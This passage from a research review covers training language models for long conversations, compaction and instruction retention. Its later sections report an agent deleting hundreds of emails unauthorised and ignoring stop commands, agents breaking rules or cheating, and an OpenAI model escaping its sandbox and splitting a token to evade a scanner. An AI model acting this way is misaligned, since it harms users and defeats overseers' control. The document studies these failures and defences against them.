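With $p=0.9$ and groups of four, the model would learn from 85% of five-turn conversations and 2% of fifty-turn ones. Each fifty-turn conversation also takes about ten times as many replies to generate.

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report how long it took to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama on conversations of 10 to 60 messages (5 to 30 turns). Supervised fine-tuning took about half an hour on two graphics processors. Reinforcement learning took about ten hours on at least three, mainly because a much larger model had to run alongside to score the replies. Generating and scoring the 1,200 conversations for each kind of task took another two to three days.

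Starting with short conversations can make success more common. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, first trained models on complete problems, then on problems split into two pieces, and so on up to five. A model moved to the next length when its average reward reached 80% of its average reward on complete problems. In a tenth of the multi-turn conversations, they withheld some of the pieces and rewarded the model for declining to answer.

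After training with the gradual schedule, Qwen3-1.7B kept 71.9% of its listed-form score in sharded conversations, up from 58.8% before training. It kept only 63.2% when trained on random lengths from one to five pieces from the start. The longest conversations were the same in both cases, so the order made the difference. Moving to longer conversations too early reduced the share to 40.9%, which was worse than no training. Withholding facts in half of the conversations reduced it to 27.4%, because the model learned to decline almost everything. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro left it at 62.7%.

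A second approach avoids practising whole conversations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, collected finished conversations in which a model did worse than it would have with all the facts in one message, and trained only the last reply. The reward has two parts. One is whether the answer is correct. The other, which they call a single-turn anchor, is

$$R_s=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right)^{1/T},$$

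where $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the reply, $x$ is the whole problem in one message and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The anchor is high when the reply resembles what the original model would have written if it had received everything at once. Like the distillation in *Found in Conversation*, it rewards the model for answering as though the earlier exchange had not misled it, and it gives useful information even when every answer in a group is wrong.

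The researchers also trained models on multi-turn histories by more ordinary methods. The table shows the percentage of arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved. In the last column, the user first gives wrong facts and later corrects them.

| Training | Facts arrive in pieces | User corrects wrong facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 66.9 |
| SFT | 74.0 | 69.4 |
| Preference training | 63.3 | 52.2 |
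| Reinforcement learning, correct answers only | 80.3 | 83.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with the anchor | 85.7 | 82.2 |

Preference training on multi-turn histories didn't improve performance on the first task and worsened it on the second. Reinforcement learning improved performance on both by 15 to 22 points. The effect of adding multi-turn data therefore depends on the training method, and a failure with one method is only weak evidence that another would fail.

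Chen, Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o trace errors in multi-turn conversations, and it attributed 70% to 90% of them to the model's earlier replies. They had selected problems that the model usually solved when it received all the facts at once, which excludes many errors caused by lack of ability. Even so, the result supports the idea that models build on their own mistakes. Training can weaken this tendency without long dialogues. After anchor training, the model's answers stayed close to its previous reply when the history was good and departed from it more often when the history was bad.

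### Evidence that short data can be enough

Earlier work on long documents gave reasons to doubt that training examples must be as long as the inputs a model will handle in use. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3 team and ProLong, a research project on long-context models, both found that mostly short instruction data was enough for good performance on long-context tasks, though Meta did need a very small share of long examples.

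Both projects had trained their models on long documents before the instruction stage, so the models could already use long texts and the short examples only had to teach them how to answer. The result is less informative about conversations, because pre-training text contains many long books and reports but probably few examples of a helpful assistant's two-hundredth reply to the same person. Finding a fact in a 300-page report is also a different skill from remaining steady with someone who has been confiding for weeks.

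Later results follow a similar pattern. The long-context safety experiments by Huang, Liu and colleagues and the dialogue experiments by Graf and colleagues both got most of their gain from short examples and the rest from longer ones.

### Character

Meta developed Ghost Attention for Llama 2 in 2023 as an early way to make an instruction last without collecting long dialogues. Meta's researchers took an existing dialogue, attached an instruction, such as to play a certain character, to every user message, and had the model write a reply. They then deleted the instruction from every message but the first and trained the model to give the same reply. They excluded the earlier replies from the error calculation because those might not have followed the instruction. The model learned to answer late in a dialogue as if it had just read the instruction, so at turn 20 it could still name the hobby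 it had been assigned at the start.

*OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, applies the same principle to much longer dialogues. It trains Qwen2.5-7B to play characters from novels. The student sees a character summary of about 100 tokens and writes its side of a dialogue, first for 20 turns and later for 40. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the same model that sees a profile of about 2,000 tokens. At each token, it shows the student what a better-informed model would have written. Another model plays the partner and asks questions about the character in 30% of its messages.

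The table shows how consistently the models stayed in character in tests of 10 and 60 turns, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | 10 turns | 60 turns | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82.0 | 60.0 | 22.0 |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 86.0 | 74.0 | 12.0 |
| Self-distillation on dialogues of up to 40 turns | 88.2 | 83.0 | 5.2 |

The self-distilled model stayed in character well past the 40 turns of its training dialogues. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the length of those dialogues, in which the model learned to recover from small slips. That is plausible, but the models in this table also differ in training method, so the comparison can't show how much dialogue length contributed.

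Results from Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training a model to imitate long conversations can make it less consistent. They trained models to play simulated users, such as a patient with depression who shouldn't recover after a couple of kind remarks. An AI judge measured the share of lines that fitted the patient's description. After SFT on conversations of up to 30 turns, the share was 67% in five-turn conversations and 52% in thirty-turn ones, compared with 74% and 57% for the untrained model. Reinforcement learning raised it to 95% and 88%. The SFT data came from models that often broke character, so the trained model presumably learned some of the same lapses. Each figure rests on only about ten conversations, but the difference between the two methods is large.

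Some direct evidence also supports the idea that the mix of dialogue lengths in training matters. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a role-play model whose developers first trained it on simulated dialogues of 15 turns. Its performance became significantly worse after ten turns. The developers reduced the problem by varying the length of the training dialogues. However, the original model's decline began within the length it had been trained on, rather than beyond it.

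Some commercial developers now train models specifically for long role-play. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes data that MiniMax created for this purpose because its general conversation data didn't exercise the skill. Language models generate the dialogues by talking to each other, and a judge rewrites weak segments. MiniMax mainly penalises clear failures, such as breaking character or contradicting the story, because these are easier to detect than good role-play. It also uses user feedback, which can show whether people enjoy a character, but an enjoyable character may still respond badly to a user in distress.

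These models all learned to play someone else. *Open Character Training* (2025) trains the assistant's own character, partly on 2,000 conversations between two copies of the model. In half of them, the copies can discuss anything, and in the other half, an instruction invites them to reflect on themselves. This gives the model practice at expressing its own character over several turns. But both copies have the same character, so these conversations give it no practice with users who flatter it, wear it down or fall in love with it.

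### Refusals

Multi-turn safety training has so far used fairly short dialogues. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists three other multi-turn safety datasets for models that handle images and text, each averaging four turns. Its own training dialogues run from one to ten turns and average six to seven. Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on safe and helpful replies. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a second model adapts the user's next message to weaknesses in the last reply from the model being trained.

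Their reward deals with a problem that also affects safety tests, which is that an average can hide one very bad reply. If $r_1,\dots,r_T$ are the scores of the replies in a conversation, the reward is

$$R=\lambda\min_t r_t+(1-\lambda)\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t .$$

In a ten-turn conversation with nine perfect replies and one that scores zero, the average score is 0.9. With $\lambda=0.5$, the reward is 0.45, so nine pleasant replies can't make up for a dangerous one.

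After training on longer dialogues, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's safety score rose from 24.7 to 64.9 on multi-turn tests, and its remaining failures came later in the conversations. Its single-turn score also rose, from 56.2 to 87.9, so the training made the model safer in general, and only part of the multi-turn gain can come from practice with longer dialogues. The trained model was still much less safe over several turns than in one.

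No published study seems to have trained an assistant's refusals or its default character on dialogues of 50 turns or more. Xu and colleagues came closest in length, with 40-turn role-play dialogues. The work of Hu and colleagues is the closest in subject, but its dialogues have ten turns. Companies may have done such training privately, and it could have caused the gains OpenAI announced in October 2025.

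A study of this kind would need the control that Graf and colleagues used. Researchers could write hundred-turn conversations in which a user slowly becomes distressed, then train one model on the full conversations and another on short excerpts with the same difficult moments and the same number of assistant replies. If both models behaved equally well at turn 100, that would mean existing training had lacked difficult moments. If only the model trained on full conversations behaved well, that would be the strongest evidence yet that length itself matters.

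## Memory, compaction and sessions without a fixed length

A model trained on hundred-turn conversations would still be used in longer ones, because software can keep a session going after it outgrows the context window by shortening or replacing the text the model receives. At turn 1,000 the model may receive no more text than at turn 50, but part of that text is now a summary, and its training may not have included such summaries.

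### How a session outlives its context window

The usual method is compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier part of a session. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe how most coding agents do it:

1. After each reply, the software around the model counts the tokens used so far.
2. When the count reaches a threshold, usually 90% to 95% of the context window, the software asks the model to summarise its work.
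3. The software opens a new context with the system message, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some products also keep the latest turns word for word.
4. When the new context fills up, the model writes another summary, which covers the previous summary as well as the newer turns.

Two other mechanisms keep information outside the context. With stored memories, software saves notes about the user or the task and inserts them into later sessions. With retrieval, the software or the model searches files and earlier chats and copies matching passages into the context. If the model never runs a search, or the search misses a passage, the stored passage has no effect on the reply. Both mechanisms work across chats, so the first turn of a new conversation can depend on months of history.

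According to the short-data account, a late turn is unfamiliar to the model because so much text comes before it. After compaction, that text may be as short as a training example, but its form is unfamiliar. A model trained only to continue complete conversations now has to continue from a summary, and later from a summary of summaries.

### The coverage argument

If the longest training conversation has $N$ turns, a session with no length limit can still run to $N+1$. Training on longer conversations increases $N$ but can't cover every possible session length.

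But the model never sees the whole session. Its next reply depends only on the text in its context window, which has a maximum size. Call the text it has just after a compaction its state, and let $G$ be a set of states that meets two conditions:

- From any state in $G$, the model behaves well until the next compaction, whatever the user writes.
- That compaction produces another state in $G$.

A session that starts in $G$ goes well until the first compaction. That compaction leads back into $G$, so the session also goes well until the second, and so on. The assistant therefore behaves well however long the session runs, even if no training conversation was longer than one stretch between compactions.

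Real models would meet these conditions only with some probability. If each stretch breaks one of them with probability at most $\delta$, whatever came before, the chance that all $n$ stretches meet them is at least $(1-\delta)^n$. With $\delta=0.1\%$, this bound is 95% for 50 stretches but under 1% for 5,000. Length still matters, but a developer has to improve only the reliability of a single stretch.

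Deciding which states belong in $G$ is harder. A summary can look harmless but omit a rule the user set an hour earlier, and a model that then breaks the rule is behaving reasonably given what it can see. So nobody can tell from the summary alone whether it belongs in $G$. Testers could also miss gradual changes. In a case like Allan Brooks's, one summary might describe the user's theory as promising, the next as important and the next as proven, and a tester who compared each summary only with the previous one might accept every step. Stored memories weaken the argument further, because the state then includes everything the model could retrieve, and that can grow without limit.

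To train for the two conditions, a developer would start practice sessions from summaries the model wrote, including poor summaries and those written late in a session. The model would practise both continuing the session and writing the next summary. Tests would have to check both skills after the first, tenth and fiftieth compactions. To show with 95% confidence that $\delta$ is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 consecutive stretches without a failure, since $0.999^{3000}\approx5\%$. The users in those stretches would also have to behave like real users, which simulated users often don't.

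### How long an instruction lasts

Suppose a user's instruction exists only in the conversation, and each compaction has an independent 98% chance of keeping it. The chance that it survives $n$ compactions is $0.98^n$, which is about 82% after 10, 36% after 50 and 13% after 100. With any fixed probability below one, the instruction will eventually be lost if the compactions continue. For a 95% chance of surviving 50, each compaction would have to keep it 99.9% of the time.

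The result is very different if a lost instruction can come back, for instance because the user repeats it or the agent rereads a file. If each compaction loses the instruction with probability $a$, and a missing instruction returns with probability $b$ before the next one, then in the long run it is present a fraction $b/(a+b)$ of the time. With $a=0.02$ and $b=0.2$, that is 91%, however long the session lasts. In an unlimited session, a modest chance of recovery therefore helps more than a better summary.

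### Instructions that summaries drop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest emails to delete but not to act until she told it to. It began deleting them anyway. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says the method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

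This explanation comes from Yue herself and accounts for only part of what happened. The agent also kept going after she told it three times to stop, and a summary is unlikely to have dropped those messages because they were new.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in 100 sessions with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in two of the 25 sessions whose summaries kept the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 whose summaries did not (37%).

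When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the missing instruction explains much of the problem but not all of it. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. The message telling the agent to continue may also have contributed, since it came only after compaction.

Wang and colleagues then placed 15 different instructions at the start of histories of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. Retention was lowest in chat histories, but the researchers made each of these by joining about 128 separate conversations on related subjects, so retention might be higher in a single real conversation. Even so, no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 instructions from real software projects. Retention was much higher in shorter histories. In one set of agent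 sessions, it reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew.

Models could break rules more often after compaction because the summary omits the rule or because the session is long. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, separated these two causes. Seven models received workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and never broke them while the rules were in view. After one compaction, they broke them in 30% of tests. In a further test, violations reached 78% after four rounds of compaction. One model, GLM-5.1, broke the rules in 60% of tests when its summary omitted them, and in none when Chen put them back into the same summary. These rates do not predict how often real products would break rules, because Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short. Summaries of 300 words kept the rule 88% of the time, and summaries of 15 words only 23%.

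Violations rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules but by only 6 for safety norms that models already follow because of their training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Compaction can delete instructions from the context, but trained refusals survive because they are stored in the model's parameters. The short-data account is mainly about trained character and refusals, so most of these failures are a separate problem. The two problems overlap when a refusal depends on context, for example when a summary omits signs of distress that would have changed the meaning of a later request.

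Salle and colleagues tracked rules through many more compactions. Their agents had to rebuild existing programs under three anti-cheating rules that appeared only in the first message.

| Compaction | Rules missing from the summary (of 3) | Share of rules remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% |

If every compaction had kept only 69% of the remaining rules, fewer than 3% would have been left after ten. Between the first compaction and the tenth, the share kept works out to about 93% each time, so a rule that survived the first summary was much less likely to be lost in each later one. These rates are averages, and the models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51, although the summary request explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

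Compaction frequency hardly affected the agents' scores on this task, because the agents could reread their own files. A developer who looked only at scores would have missed the lost rules. The same imbalance appeared in 44 real coding sessions, where the next summary kept 81% of users' instructions overall but dropped 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, compared with 6.2% of those about what to build. The lost rules did not cause the cheating that Salle and colleagues saw, because it began before the first compaction.

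### The same questions before and after compaction

Compaction can also help, because it shortens the text the model has to process. In *MIRAGE*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed seven models six charts and screenshots early in a session, then asked the same questions at four later points. The table shows the percentage of answerable questions for which the model both gave the right value and named the right source.

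| Model | 23,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5 | 43.9 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54.0 | 18.4 | 1.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.8 | 54.0 | 18.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 72.0 | 61.0 | 41.0 | 37.8 |
| InternVL3.5-20B | 20.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.0 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 29.0 |

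After compaction, three open models that had lost most or all of their accuracy by 80,000 tokens recovered part of it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B got worse. A single curve of accuracy against length can't describe both patterns, so a developer has to test a model's performance after compaction separately.

Retrieval didn't reliably make up for what compaction lost. Liu and colleagues found that requiring the three Qwen models to use a search tool raised their scores by 14 to 21 points at 80,000 tokens, but lowered them by 8 to 26 points after compaction. In one example, the search ran correctly but returned nothing. The experiment tested only the recall of facts after one compaction, so it doesn't show how character or refusals would change.

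### Training that includes summaries

The best support for the coverage argument comes from work on long documents. In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to read a document in pieces of 5,000 tokens and rewrite a memory of about 1,000 tokens after each piece. The training documents were about 60,000 tokens long and took 12 rewrites. The 7-billion-parameter version answered 81% of questions correctly on documents of 7,000 tokens and 72% on documents of 3.5 million tokens, which take about 700 rewrites. A similar model with a million-token window read each document whole, and its accuracy fell from 62% to zero at 896,000 tokens.

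If the trained model's accuracy fell at a steady rate, each rewrite lowered it by less than 0.02%, far less than the hypothetical 2%. But the model had the question while it read, so it could use it to decide what to keep. An assistant writing a summary at turn 400 has to decide without seeing what will be needed at turn 900.

Reasoning shows a similar pattern. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to reason in chunks of 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, software deleted nearly everything except the question and the last few thousand tokens. Training capped total reasoning at 24,000 tokens, but the model kept improving when allowed more, while a model trained in the ordinary way levelled off. *Reasoning Cache* alternates between reasoning and summarising, and reports gains at lengths about ten times those in training.

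In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) made compaction part of reinforcement learning for agents. The model writes its own summaries during a task, and training rewards both the summaries and the actions if the task succeeds. The table shows the percentage of 200 software problems that each of two models solved with compaction switched on.

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
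| None beyond the starting model | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 48.2 | 62.5 |
| With compaction, summaries not rewarded | 54.5 | 64.5 |
| With compaction, summaries rewarded | 56.0 | 66.4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score without compaction from 47.3 to 52.5, but the gain disappeared when compaction was on. Li and colleagues also trained a version of GLM-4.5-Air on uncompacted sessions of up to 160,000 tokens. It scored 64.0 in long uncompacted sessions, compared with 61.8 for the version trained with compaction, but when compaction was on it scored 62.8 to the other version's 66.4. Each version did better in the format it was trained on, as one would expect if continuing from a summary is a distribution shift of its own.

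This kind of training is already in commercial use. Li and colleagues report that their method was used in training GLM-5.2. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, say that the coding company Cursor uses the same general approach to train its Composer model on tasks much longer than the model's context window. But in a test of a small model on arithmetic, *Agent-R1* (2025) reports worse results from training with summaries than from just keeping the most recent text.

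What these models learn to keep depends on the reward. Li and colleagues reward only success at the task, which doesn't train a model to preserve a rule that the task can succeed without. *CoMem* (2026) uses a broader target, training a summariser so that an agent acts as it would have with the full history. This could preserve a user's rules if the agent obeys them when it has the full history, but if the agent has already drifted from them, the summariser would learn to preserve the drift.

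### Keeping important information out of the summary

A developer can avoid relying on summaries by storing rules separately. Chen had software copy the rule word for word into the context after every compaction. This added about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero in all seven models, while the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Wang and colleagues used a small model to pick out instructions from the user's messages and keep them in a list. The list retained 90% to 95% of the instructions, and compliance on two-choice questions rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

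In the survival example, copying a rule brings its chance of survival close to one, which no amount of training on longer dialogues can guarantee. But copying works only for rules that someone has stated clearly enough to copy, so it can miss a user's growing distress, which may never appear in any single sentence.

In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries meant for such cases. These are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern, such as suicide or violence. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note and how long to take it into account. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the notes and to recognise warning signs that build up within one conversation.

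OpenAI tested these changes on difficult cases designed to resemble high-risk situations:

| Setting | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | +50% | +16% |
| Across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | +39% | +52% |

The figures are improvements in how often the model gave the intended safe response. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The results within one conversation also include the effect of the new training and policies, so the improvement there can't be attributed to the notes alone.

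In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a note can affect later conversations without the user being able to notice it. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

Safety summaries can supply warning signs that would otherwise be missing from a model's context. Longer training dialogues can't do this, because no training helps a model respond to a sign that isn't in its context. The model still needs training to respond well to the summaries. They also don't address flattery or a gradual change of character unless a developer decides to cover those too.

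### A model built to run for days

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the public contest it was working on called for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted publicly. In another test, a scanner blocked it from using an access token, so it split the token into two pieces that the scanner didn't recognise.

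Existing evaluations had not caught this behaviour, and OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents. Because each step may look acceptable by itself, it also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the ones they missed were minor.

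OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. This is some of the most direct support from a developer for training on long sessions, but OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't say how long the training sessions were or whether short ones would have worked as well. Forgetting also doesn't explain the access token case, in which the model stated openly that it was getting around the scanner. Earlier models had given up when they met such obstacles. Better memory for instructions would not necessarily stop a persistent model from looking for ways around them, so developers would still need a monitor that can interrupt the session.
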